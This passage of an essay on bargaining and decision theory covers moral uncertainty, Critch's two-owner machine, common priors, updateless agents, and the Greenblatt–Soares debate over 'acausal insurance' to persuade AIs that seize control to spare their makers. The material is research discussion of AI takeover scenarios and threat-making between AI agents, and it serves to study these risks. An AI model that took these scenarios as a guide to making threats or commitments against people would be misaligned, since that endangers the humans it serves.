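Their other main objection concerns how much to bargain over at once. Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving money to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to homeless people. She gives even odds to two theories. On one, the donation matters a great deal, and killing one is slightly better than letting two die. On the other, not killing matters a great deal, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny should toss a coin for each, which on the paper's numbers is worth 0 on average to each theory. If they bargain over both together, she should let the two die and give to extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each.

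Demski's hypotheses bargain over a whole policy, so they can find trades of this kind, such as the puppies and rainbows swap. But nobody can bargain over everything at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller selection of choices would be arbitrary. Maximising the average avoids this problem as long as the theories agree that the choices are separate.

Bargaining does better than averaging when a theory is very improbable but claims enormous stakes. Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, so averaging can lead her to spend nearly all her time and money on them. Maximizing the Nash product usually avoids this, because the result doesn't depend on the scale of a theory's numbers. It can still happen if the disagreement point is terrible for the more probable theory, because almost any deal is then an improvement for that theory.

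Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising the average, which adjusts each theory's scale to the range or spread of its scores. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

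## Two owners who disagree about the odds

The even split of the pot depends on each party giving itself an even chance of being strong. Suppose agent A instead gives itself a chance *p*. Behind its own veil, a deal that leaves *x* units with the strong party is worth

p√x + (1 − p)√(100 − x)

to A. At the best split, one more unit must add as much to this total in the strong position as in the weak one, so

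p / √x = (1 − p) / √(100 − x).

Rearranging and squaring gives

(100 − x) / x = ((1 − p) / p)².

The weak share divided by the strong share equals the square of the odds of being weak. If A gives itself a 90% chance of being strong, its odds of being weak are 1 to 9, so the shares are in the ratio 1 to 81. A therefore chooses a split of about 99/1 in favor of the strong side instead of 50/50.

| Chance A gives itself of being strong | Split A chooses, strong party's share first |
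|---|---|
| 50% | 50/50 |
| 55% | 60/40 |
| 71% | 86/14 |
| 90% | 99/1 |

Under the Nash solution, parties who already know their positions split the total 86/14. An agent that thinks it has a 71% chance of being strong would choose the same split behind a veil, so the veil gives the weak party nothing extra. If the agent puts that chance above about 55%, the split it chooses gives the strong party more than the 60 units it could secure alone, so the strong party has no reason to back out.

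If B agrees that A has a 90% chance of being strong, B expects to be weak and wants the weak party to get 99 units, so the two want opposite splits even though they agree about the odds. If the veil also hid which of them was A, both would choose 50/50, because each would have an equal chance of being the strong one. But if each thinks that it is the one with the 90% chance, both choose to give the strong party 99 units without bargaining, although they can't both be right about the odds.

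### A machine with two owners

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what two people with different beliefs should agree on if they build one machine to act for both of them. They want the machine's policy to be Pareto-optimal when each owner calculates expected utility from their own beliefs.

The proof starts from the fact that the machine can toss a weighted coin at the outset to choose between any two policies. This means that the pairs of expected utilities the owners can reach form a region without dents. Any point on the outer edge of such a region maximises

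w₁ × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × E₂(U₂)

for some pair of weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, where E₁(U₁) is Alice's expected utility by her own beliefs and E₂(U₂) is Bob's by his.

A single agent would maximise the same sum if it thought there was a probability w₁ that the world works as Alice believes and that her utility is the one that counts, and a probability w₂ that both things are true of Bob. When that agent makes an observation *o*, it becomes more confident in whichever owner's beliefs made *o* more likely. The weight on Alice's utility becomes

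w₁P₁(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)),

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to *o*. Critch's theorem is that every Pareto-optimal policy has to shift the weights in this way.

In one of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If the owners start with equal weights and the Horsemen appear, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so her share is about 82%. If the Horsemen don't appear, the weights are 0.05 and 0.40, and her share is about 11%. Both owners are happy with this beforehand, because by their own odds each expects to end up with about 75% of the weight on average.

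If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) would be equal for every observation, so they would cancel out of the formula and the weights would never change. The machine would then maximise a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The imaginary agent in the proof is like the machine that didn't know whether its makers valued puppies or rainbows, except that each hypothesis pairs a set of values with a set of beliefs. Critch points out that this pairing is a fiction, since nothing about the Horsemen makes Alice's values correct. Someone who acted on such a mixture might still feel that they were learning the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

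The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that always serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, although Bob would never agree to build it. The owners have to settle the weights by bargaining, just as Demski's fair prior resulted from a bargain between hypotheses.

### A fair split or a settled bet

Critch also describes a robot that will see a cake and can give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to either owner and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each owner expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing it. A robot with fixed weights can't do as well for both owners. It halves the cake if the weights are fairly even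 and otherwise gives it all to the same owner whatever the colour.

Critch describes the shifting weights as a way of settling bets, which seems right. Whatever colour the cake looks, one owner gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so their utilities add up to 30 instead of the 40 they would get from sharing. Anyone who judged the policy by a single set of odds would therefore think it lowered the total. At even odds, each owner could expect only 15. The extra 7 that each expects exists only because they use different probabilities.

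The owners could still call the policy fair in the sense that both freely accepted it on terms that looked equally good to each of them. But when the Horsemen appear, Bob's weight falls to 18% because he has lost a bet, even though his needs are as important as before. If the veil is meant to stop people from being treated worse because of bad luck, it fails to protect Bob from the bad luck of having had the wrong beliefs.

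After losing, a Bob who updates would want to switch off the machine, but an updateless Bob would leave it running because the policy was good by his prior. His situation would be stranger than that of the strong party that shares the pot, because he has to stand by odds he now thinks were poor, whereas that party had reasonable odds and drew the better position.

### Whether rational parties must share a prior

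Alice and Bob would have nothing to bet on if they had a common prior. The game theorist Robert Aumann defended the assumption that people do, which economists sometimes call the Harsanyi doctrine, in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). He explains that people with a common prior can still give different probabilities to the same event, but only because they have had different information. In his view, people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing.

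Critch assumes that the two owners, Alice and Bob, have common knowledge of each other's beliefs (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on). Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Alice and Bob must therefore have started from different priors, since different information alone can't explain their disagreement.

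Aumann asked why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, and Morris (1995) took up the question again in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*. Aumann answered that utilities express tastes, and people can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is but not what their own tastes should be. We also criticise people who let their wishes affect their estimates.

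He also argued that theories become too permissive without the assumption that players share a prior. In one of his examples, what one player wins the other loses, and a player who reasons in the standard way should win exactly 1. With different priors, both players can act rationally and each expect to win 3 from the other. Critch's owners are in a similar position, because each expects to profit from the other's mistake.

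Several economists doubt that a common prior makes sense in most situations. People have beliefs about the world and about each other's beliefs, but there was usually no earlier stage at which they all knew the same things. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul argues that the prior stage is meaningless if Aumann's model only describes people's current beliefs, and that taking the stage literally departs from the Bayesian view Aumann was defending. Ken Binmore and Adam Brandenburger objected to treating the common prior as what people would believe behind a veil of ignorance.

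Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, try to defend the assumption by giving it a meaning that doesn't involve an earlier stage. Roughly, people's beliefs fit a common prior if there is nothing they openly disagree about. In an example they take from Gul, one person expects a certain quantity to be 0.11, the other expects it to be 0.12, and each knows what the other expects, so their beliefs can't fit a common prior. By this definition, people have a common prior roughly when there is no bet they would all accept.

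The rescue makes the common-prior assumption clear but no more likely to be true. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proves that the combinations of beliefs that fit a common prior have measure zero, so beliefs chosen at random would almost never fit one. Real beliefs are not random, but two parties still need some reason to share a prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defence of the assumption purely formal.

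Gul's objection is somewhat weaker for updateless agents. Such an agent's prior determines what it does now, so the prior is meaningful even if the agent never had a time when it knew nothing else. But this doesn't imply that two agents share a prior. Aumann's argument applies only to people who have always had the same information, and two agents that developed separately have not.

### Keeping separate priors or agreeing on one

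Critch's theorem lets each party keep its own prior, which avoids any argument about whose is correct. But it requires each party to know what the other believes, and Critch warns that the owners may have a motive to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate what they could get without a deal. If Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, she should treat his beliefs as evidence, and she might accept a smaller weight in exchange for what he knows.

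Different priors are more dangerous when the parties can't build a machine together. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, describes someone who demands resources and threatens harm if the target refuses. The threatener may or may not be committed to carrying out the threat.

Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target should then give in if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20%. A committed threatener who believes that the target puts this chance at 30% will make the threat. If the target puts it at 10%, it will refuse, and the threatener will carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If both used the same number and knew it, this could not happen, because the target would give in above 20% and a committed threatener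 would not make the threat below 20%.

Clifton suggests that the people who build such agents could agree in advance on how to set a common prior for dangerous encounters. They could agree on a measure of how well different probabilities fit the evidence that both sides can see, and use whichever probability fits best. Averaging the two sides' reported probabilities would not work, because the target would gain by reporting a low one.

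Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, explains why the agents may find it hard to agree on a prior. Many priors are reasonable, and no rule of rationality singles one out. Each choice favours one side, so choosing a prior is another bargaining problem. In the pot example, replacing an even prior with one that makes the strong position 90% likely gives the strong party another 49 units. Torges thinks human developers are better placed to agree than their systems will be, because they know less about which arrangement would benefit them. They would be behind a real veil of ignorance, but only until they learned more.

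### A prior based on simplicity

Parties that can't agree on whose prior to use might look for a neutral one. A well-known candidate is the Solomonoff prior, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its weight for each additional bit of length. Macé and colleagues suggest that favouring simple hypotheses could be a useful starting point, although the exact calculation would often be beyond any agent.

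Simplicity depends on the programming language. Suppose that in A's language, the program in which A is strong is three bits shorter than the one in which A is weak. A then gives itself odds of 8 to 1 of being strong and chooses a split of about 98/2. In another language, the program in which A is weak could be three bits shorter, and A would choose about 2/98.

Statisticians usually worry little about such differences, because evidence eventually outweighs them. Aumann recalls that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, liked to point out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. Updateless agents can't rely on this, because they keep weighing possible worlds by their original odds. A difference between languages could therefore affect their choices forever.

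### A prior that grows with awareness

All of these priors assume that an agent has already thought of every possibility. Macé and colleagues describe open-minded agents, which rewrite their prior when they discover a new possibility, as Alice did in the game of Chicken when she thought of drivers who never swerve.

If Alice treats the two types of driver as equally likely, never swerving is worth ½ × (−10) = −5 to her, and swerving when the other driver keeps going is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves.

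Alice could set the new prior by giving every possibility equal probability. Or she could keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, lowering them to give the new one some probability, which philosophers call reverse Bayesianism. Macé and colleagues note a published objection to reverse Bayesianism, that discovering a possibility can be relevant to the relative probabilities of the old ones.

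Suppose A assumes that the larger agent will be strong. A is probably larger, so it gives itself a 90% chance of being strong. It then realises that a lottery might assign the positions instead. If it gives each method an even chance, its chance of being strong falls to 70%, and its preferred split of the pot moves from 99/1 to about 84/16. If A had kept its old odds, it would still prefer 99/1, even though its reason for those odds had become much weaker. If B is weak, it has a motive to mention the lottery to A.

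Because others can exploit open-mindedness in this way, Macé and colleagues also define an agent that changes its mind only if doing so would not make it exploitable. In Chicken, this agent never swerves, so it avoids exploitation by normal drivers but crashes into crazy ones. Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that swerves. They also worry about agents that commit too early. In a commitment race, each side hurries to commit to a hard line first, because the other side then has to give way. The faster an agent commits, the more possibilities it is likely to have missed, such as other parties' ideas about what is fair.

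### Learning which prior to trust

In 2024, Abram Demski defended open-mindedness with a different kind of case. An agent begins with an even chance of living on Earth or in Lizard World, where powerful lizards reward agents whose policy is to behave as updateful agents do. On Earth, the agent faces counterfactual mugging, where a policy of paying is worth 450. If the lizards' reward is larger than 450, the updateless agent refuses to pay, even after living on Earth for years without seeing a lizard.

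The agent's prior has made it follow the wishes of imaginary creatures. An updateful agent would have stopped considering the lizards as soon as it saw that it was on Earth. Demski argues that a prior broad enough to let an agent learn about any world is likely to contain many strange possibilities like this. Puzzles about updateless choice usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent's prior matches the puzzle.

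One commenter replied that the lizards would matter only if they outweighed other imaginary creatures that reward the opposite behaviour. Demski accepted that the essay had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. Another commenter pointed out that updating doesn't correct all such beliefs, since someone convinced that a silent god rewards people after death for not eating apples may avoid apples all their life. Demski thought updateless agents had this problem as well as their own.

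As a remedy, Demski considers an agent that chooses updatelessly but updates its prior on evidence after a delay. This agent will pay in many new counterfactual muggings, but it will eventually stop paying a predictor that returns every week to collect for the same coin toss. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this rule, and offers it mainly to show what ordinary updateless choice leaves out.

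If A learns that it is strong, it will keep sharing only until its prior incorporates that fact. The weak party can therefore rely on the deal they made behind the veil only if the pot is divided before then.

Demski also considers the objection that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, and replies that people don't know exactly what their prior is. If the designers of an AI had narrowed human beliefs down to two candidate priors, they would want it to find out which was correct rather than average over both forever. This is a good reason to learn which prior one endorses, but two agents that do so may still endorse different ones.

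The critic's strongest argument is that an agent that departs from updateless choice has a reason to rewrite itself to choose updatelessly. Demski answered that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched some basic results about when agents, including several versions of updateless agents, preserve their own way of making decisions.

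### Whether two agents reach the same veil

In 2024, Martín Soto argued that advanced agents are unlikely to step behind the same veil. Each agent has to decide which information to let affect its choices. Using more information helps it respond to its situation, but can also let others manipulate it or prevent it from cooperating with versions of itself in other situations. It has to judge each case by its prior, and agents with different priors reach different judgements.

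Soto thought it less than 50% likely that superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and choose from behind roughly the same veil when trading acausally. Greater intelligence may not help. Soto compared the problem to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves.

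Soto also did not expect competition to make every agent updateless. An agent that stakes everything on its prior may win a lot when the prior is right and lose badly when it is wrong, so more cautious agents could outlast it. But agents that always respond to others' moves may lose most of their resources to exploitation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an updateless agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. The only exception would be if someone else punished it for knowing something, and he argued that anyone who did so would end up worse off.

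Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn anything, and admitted to caricaturing such agents as scared of information. The difficulty was whether an agent's actions should depend on what it learned, and agents with different priors would answer differently even with the same facts. Yudkowsky explained in his reply how one agent can remain consistent with its past self, but two agents can each do this perfectly and still divide the pot differently, one at 50/50 and the other at 99/1.

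## Civilisations insuring one another before they know which will survive

Two agents are more likely to choose from behind the same veil if they are ignorant in the same way. In 2024 the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Nate Soares debated a case in which civilisations might be ignorant in the same way. Many civilisations, perhaps in different universes, are about to build AI far more capable than themselves. Some will keep control of it and become immensely rich, and others will lose control and die. None yet knows which group it will be in.

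The argument took place in the comments on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi proposed that if humanity keeps control of its AI, it should spend a little of its wealth on the goals of AIs that take over but leave their makers alive, at a rate of perhaps ten planets for one. An AI that expected such rewards would do better by sparing its makers. Matolcsi later commented that he would now describe the plan as an "acausal insurance contract" between young civilisations that do not know their chances of survival.

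### What the insurance pays

Suppose that a share *s* of the civilisations survive and that each survivor controls the same amount of resources. Each pays a fraction *f* of what it has, and the failed civilisations share the proceeds equally. Each failed civilisation then gets

f · s / (1 − s).

If *f* is one millionth and 15% of civilisations survive, this is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ of a universe. If only 0.1% survive, it is about 10⁻⁹.

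Figures that Matolcsi takes from the philosopher Toby Ord imply that around 15 billion galaxies are within reach, so compensation of a billionth of a universe would be about 15 galaxies. But an AI that spares a planet may lose much more than the planet itself. If it can't strip the planet to build its first factories, it starts expanding later, and Matolcsi estimates that each year's delay loses it up to one hundred-millionth of everything it could have reached. If 15% of civilisations survive, the pool could compensate for almost 18 years of delay, but if only 0.1% survive, it could compensate for about five weeks unless the survivors raised their contributions.

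The survivors usually can't send anything to the places where others failed. They would instead use part of their own universe for whatever a failed civilisation's AI wants, such as paperclips, and the AI would spare its makers in return. This acausal trade works only if the AI cares about paperclips in places it will never reach, much as the nosy puppy-lovers cared about puppies in the other world.

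A civilisation gives up *f* with probability *s* and receives *f* · *s* / (1 − *s*) with probability 1 − *s*. The expected loss and gain are both *s* · *f*, so the pool doesn't increase its members' expected resources, and it reduces them if the AIs take a share in return for cooperating. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for someone who only wants to maximise total good. Everyone else gains for the same reason that the parties gained by splitting the pot evenly, since a small part of a universe matters far more to people who would otherwise be dead than to people who own the rest of it.

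### Why everyone would sign

At first Greenblatt argued that civilisations would pay to rescue aliens in general, partly to save themselves. Soares saw no reason in decision theory for a competent civilisation to pay for especially foolish ones. Greenblatt conceded that he had been confused, because the argument is clearer for a civilisation paying to save itself or one much like it. He then recast the argument as insurance, based on what a civilisation would have wanted before it learned anything about the dangers of AI.

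His example has three planets, each with an independent 1/2 chance of losing control. The inhabitants badly want to live and would each give up a thousandth of their future wealth to avoid dying. Suppose they agree that any surviving planet will rescue the others, but only those that would have done the same. A planet then dies only if all three lose control, so its chance of dying falls from 1/2 to 1/8. In exchange, it accepts a 3/8 chance of having to pay for a rescue. Soares agreed that the planets would sign if they had no other options.

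He doubted that real civilisations are in this position. People don't let a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour into an insurance pool against cancer, though they may give to his fundraiser as charity. The smoker could argue that everyone would have wanted the pool before they checked themselves for tumours, but the others could correctly answer that they don't smoke.

Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he took up smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people who each have a one in ten chance of one day owning a galaxy. At the age of ten, each can promise a millionth of that galaxy to pay for health care for those who end up without a galaxy. If each galaxy had 100 billion stars, each winner would hand over 100,000 stars, or about 11,000 for each person who missed out. Most people would sign, but according to Greenblatt, real societies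 have little insurance of this kind because of irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection.

### When the good risks leave the pool

After the tests, adverse selection threatened the health insurance pool because the members least likely to need it had a reason to leave.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 civilisations, 100 are careful and 900 are careless. Ninety of the careful ones will survive, but only 60 of the careless ones. Each survivor gives up a millionth of its resources.

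| Who is in the pool | Survive | Fail | What each failed civilisation gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 150 | 850 | 1.8 ten-millionths |
| Careful civilisations only | 90 | 10 | 90 ten-millionths |
| Careless civilisations only | 60 | 840 | 0.7 ten-millionths |

A careful civilisation in the common pool gets back, on average, about 2% of what it contributes. If the careful civilisations form their own pool, the same contribution gives them 50 times as much protection, and the careless ones lose more than half of their protection. The most careful of the remaining civilisations then have a reason to leave too. A civilisation that didn't know which kind it was would prefer the common pool, as long as each extra share of a universe was worth less to it than the last.

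Soares expected competent civilisations to find out that they were competent by thinking a little further. Greenblatt agreed that they could, but thought they would rather not act on what they learned. Suppose each planet gives itself a 50% chance of losing control, and some more thought would show it that the chance is really either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Before doing that thinking, every planet would rather sign the deal than wait to decide until afterwards.

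Matolcsi also wanted the veil to hide how large a civilisation's universe was, so that those in large universes would rescue those in small ones. He admitted that this arrangement could collapse, starting with the largest universes. Once civilisations know how universes vary in size, those in the largest one know that nobody in a larger one can rescue them, so they have no selfish reason left to help the others.

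### Coin tosses and facts you can work out

When an updateless agent weighs the two results of a fair coin toss, either could have happened, and thinking can't tell it which will. If it instead weighs whether a digit of pi is odd or even, one of the two is impossible, and the agent can calculate which. It has to keep giving the impossible case weight even after it has done the calculation. Soares pointed out that nobody has a good theory of how to do this.

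Whether a civilisation will survive depends partly on chance events in its history, which are like coin tosses. It also depends on how difficult advanced AI is to control, which is more like a digit of pi, since a good enough thinker could in principle work it out. Greenblatt thought this distinction didn't matter. He compared the situation to counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin, and said updateless decision theory was meant for exactly this kind of problem.

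Soares answered that an agent can beat a careless predictor who uses a digit. Suppose the predictor asks you for 100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, the predictor gives you 1,000, provided you would have paid if it had been odd. Your policy is to calculate the digit whenever the predictor asks for money. If it is odd, you refuse. If it is even, the predictor has to imagine asking you for the 100. The imagined you calculates the digit, sees that it is even, realises that the request isn't real, and pays. You never lose 100, and you collect 1,000 if the digit is even.

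According to Soares, a more careful predictor therefore has to offer to pay you for making a choice that doesn't depend on the digit. You are free to work the digit out, as long as you would have chosen the same way without knowing it. You give up the benefit of acting on the fact, which economists call the value of information, so you should accept only if the predictor offers more than that. Acting on a late digit of pi is worth almost nothing outside the game, so the offer is probably a good one. But if the fact is how well you can think, ignoring it could spoil almost every other decision you make.

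On Soares's reading, the insurance contract requires this second, harmful kind of ignorance. A civilisation has to pay a millionth of its wealth on the basis of reasoning that neither depends on how competent it is nor is especially skilful. He compared this to a contract that is "void if you try to read the fine print", and thought a competent civilisation would be right to suspect that somebody was trying to cheat it. In the table, a careful civilisation that agrees to ignore its own carefulness gives up 90 ten-millionths of a universe and gets 1.8 ten-millionths, and nothing else in the pool makes up the difference.

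Greenblatt replied that the pool could consist only of civilisations that looked about as competent as ours, so nobody would need to fool a more competent one. If Soares gave humanity a 15% chance of keeping control, he should give each of the others about the same chance, and any of them, including humanity, might be the one that keeps control and has to help the rest. The survivors can work out the details later.

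This answers the charge of fleecing, but it doesn't give the survivors a reason to keep the agreement once they know they have survived. Greenblatt relies on their being updateless to supply that reason.

### Paying without having promised

Soares was willing to pay in some cases. In the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he foresees that you will pay him when you get there. Soares said that he would pay without needing to commit himself beforehand, because when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines that the driver left him to die in the desert. Someone who is worse at imagining alternatives might need a commitment in order to pay.

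He expects competent survivors to look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong, search for anyone able to save them there, and give them something in return. They wouldn't discount those branches for not being the real one. If he is right, it doesn't matter that nobody made an agreement in time, which was Armstrong's objection to insuring against never existing. Greenblatt agreed, and said he spoke of commitments only because they are easier to explain.

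People who don't reason like this may need to make a promise, and it is doubtful that they would keep it. Matolcsi worried that a million years after a narrow escape, he would no longer see why he should spend ten planets on strangers, so he wanted to commit his future self. One commenter compared this to a child telling their adult self to spend all their money on comic books. Matolcsi thought that an adult probably would keep such a promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of their fortune. The commenter answered that a rich person today has few good uses left for the money, but someone filling a universe with good lives would feel the loss much more.

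Another commenter cared only about the real world and saw no reason to act as if other worlds mattered. Such a person would sign the contract today but would have no reason to honour it after surviving.

### Civilisations that fail together

The formula uses the share of civilisations that survive, which can differ from a civilisation's estimate of its own chances. If you give humanity a 15% chance of surviving, you might think that about 15% of similar civilisations survive, or that there is a 15% chance that they all do and an 85% chance that none does. In the second case the insurance is useless, because either no civilisation needs rescuing or none is left to do the rescuing.

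An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be fairly hard, so that 29.9% of civilisations manage it, or extremely hard, so that 0.1% do. The average is still 15%. With contributions of a millionth, each failed civilisation gets about 4.3 ten-millionths of a universe if the problem is fairly hard and one billionth, over 400 times less, if it is extremely hard. Almost three fifths of all failures happen when the problem is extremely hard, so most claims are made when the pool is smallest.

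Soares thought something like this was likely. Much of the probability he gave to disaster came from worlds where a far wiser civilisation could meet the challenge and ours is nowhere close to doing so. Pooling with aliens who look as doomed as we do would then help little more than pooling with other versions of human history since about 12,000 years ago.

Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of the civilisations would survive, and that this would easily be enough to rescue the rest. His own forecast was that 30% of similar civilisations would avoid AI takeover in those cases, and he put the chance of takeover in our universe at 35%. Whether 0.1% is enough depends on how much the AIs demand. That share of survivors could meet a demand for many planets, but could not compensate the AIs for a year's delay at Matolcsi's upper estimate unless each survivor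 contributed about ten times as much.

The two also argued about whether other branches of our own history could rescue us. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and humanity may survive in some of them. Soares calculated that if survival depended on 75 even-odds events all going well, the surviving branches would be too rare to secure the others a single star, even if they offered everything they had. Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that if Soares's own work could noticeably change the odds of disaster, then accidents such as who falls ill in a given year must change them by far more than this. Soares said that 75 was the point at which the surviving branches would have too little to offer for a rescue, not his estimate of the odds. He added that if the branches had split fifty years ago, 75 such events would very likely have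 been enough for some of them to survive, because the events would have changed who was born.

Soares's worries about adverse selection and about civilisations failing together are hard to address at the same time. If the civilisations in a pool are all similar, none knows it is a better risk than the others, but they tend to fail for the same reasons. Very different civilisations are less likely to fail together, but some can tell they are better risks.

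Two rival states avoid the second problem almost entirely, because one wins when the other loses. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that mutual insurance needs risks that are not perfectly correlated, and considers a deal between the United States and China. In its example, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI, which would give it 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with 1. Each values resources logarithmically, so this gamble is worth the same to it as 100 units for certain. Both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each.

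The gain shrinks as the sides learn who is likely to win. A side with a 90% chance values the gamble at about 3,980 units and still prefers the even split, but above about 92% it prefers the gamble. Forethought therefore sees a case for making such deals early, although the means of enforcing them would be largely untested. Greenblatt's civilisations need no enforcement if they are updateless, but they also can't check on one another.

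### Better insurance elsewhere

Even if the pool worked, Soares expected the survivors to find better insurance. A competent civilisation might contain a few rogues with a small chance of launching a dangerous AI too early. The civilisation could work out what that AI would want far more precisely than what an alien AI would want, and make it an offer directly. Soares guessed that there were many such opportunities, and that they would use up the whole insurance budget before any of it went to distant strangers.

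He also wondered why the rescuers would trade with a distant AI at all, when they could pick a dead civilisation at random and recreate it themselves. If they did try to trade, other bidders might offer the AI more for its resources. Aliens might also save something other than what we want to save. For instance, they might give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, in a way that many people would not survive.

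Greenblatt answered that people needed only one scheme that worked, and that keeping them alive takes very few of a universe's resources. This is good reason to expect that some insurance is possible, but it doesn't show that the civilisations most in need of it could get any. The better options Soares describes are open mainly to competent civilisations, so they make adverse selection worse.

Rescue might also come from kindness rather than insurance. Soares noticed that people who say they would save doomed aliens rarely add the condition that the aliens would have done the same for them. Without that condition, a failed civilisation gets help whatever its own policy was, so the prospect of help gives it no reason to pay if it survives. Matolcsi suggested that our decision to pay was partly responsible for others' decisions to pay. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry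 a woman out of a burning building and thinks, "I would do that too if I were big and strong," though the child's decision has almost nothing to do with the rescue.

### Trading with partners who turn out not to exist

Another commenter defended the insurance, starting with who the parties are. Humans can't rescue aliens or make their own choices depend on what aliens would do. If humanity succeeds, the AI it builds will be able to do both, so that AI is the real party to the contract. Soares estimated about an 85% chance that this AI would never exist, and he seemed to think that other agents would refuse to trade with an AI that didn't exist.

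The commenter granted that an agent buying insurance for itself might insist on partners who actually exist, since it wants protection against a bad outcome and not just a good average. But an agent that always wants more resources, such as a paperclip maximiser, should be willing to trade with a partner that merely had some chance of existing. Considering such partners gives the agent more deals to choose from, and those that badly want to avoid disaster will offer very generous terms. However, the agent will often spend resources and get nothing back, so the terms have to be good enough to make up for this, as when Nesov's predictor offers 10,000 against 100.

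An agent that reasons like this discounts a partner's offer by the chance the partner had of existing, not by how common the partner turned out to be. A 15% chance means dividing the offer's value by about seven, which a generous partner can easily make up for, whereas dividing it by 2⁷⁵ would leave almost nothing.

The commenter also answered the point that ignorance can be harmful. A civilisation's competence may well affect how its members reason, but the AI that signs for them is extremely capable however careless its makers were. It can ignore whether civilisations like theirs usually succeed, much as it could ignore a digit of pi, without damaging the rest of its thinking. The commenter suggests that such an AI would consider all the physical facts about its partner's civilisation up to some date, but ignore some of the logical facts that determine whether a civilisation like that succeeds.

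This is the best reply in the discussion to Soares's point about ignorance, but it depends heavily on the AI's prior. An AI whose prior already includes the fact that its makers were careful has no reason to set that fact aside, and will prefer to pool with others like itself. The commenter also acknowledged other obstacles, including the resources needed to find partners and the possibility that few AIs would be updateless. The commenter put the chance that some insurance trade would save a substantial part of humanity at about 30%, assuming humanity loses control and nothing that takes fewer resources saves it.

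### What they conceded

Soares withdrew two of his arguments. The first was that no survivor would have enough resources to trade for a whole universe. He dropped it when Greenblatt pointed out that the AI would give up only about a planet's worth of resources. The second was that rescuers could never work out which of countless possible AIs to compensate. He and Matolcsi were settling the terms of a $100 bet on this, to be decided by judges, when Matolcsi convinced him that he was wrong. Rescuers can compensate AIs with a wide range of goals, and each AI then gains on average by cooperating. Soares accepted that the share of rescuers acting on something like a contract was therefore not vanishingly small.

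He kept his views on the size of the premiums and on civilisations failing together. He still expected other things, such as aliens buying stored copies of human minds for their own reasons, to matter far more than insurance.

Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save anyone. If kindness left many people unsaved, he guessed that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's.

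## Parties who know their own type from the start

Greenblatt's civilisations could make their deal because none of them yet knew whether it would itself survive. Other agents are never ignorant of their own situation in this way. A civilisation in a distant part of the universe may always have known its values and abilities, yet still have something to gain from a deal with civilisations that value other things.

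Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues that parties who know their own type from the start should cooperate. It begins with a game in which 20 people who reason alike each choose, without communicating, between adding $2 to everyone else's winnings and adding $5 to their own. Taking the $5 earns a person more whatever the others do. But people who reason alike will probably choose alike, and they get $38 each if they all give and $5 each if they all take.

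Oesterheld thinks a very large universe puts us in a similar game. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and your world has little of it left. You could prevent a little more of it, or you could do a great deal for people who care about art. Somewhere far away, someone who cares only about art lives in a world with plenty of art and suffering. If the two of you reason alike, your decision to help with art is evidence that the other person will reduce suffering.

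### Bargaining between types

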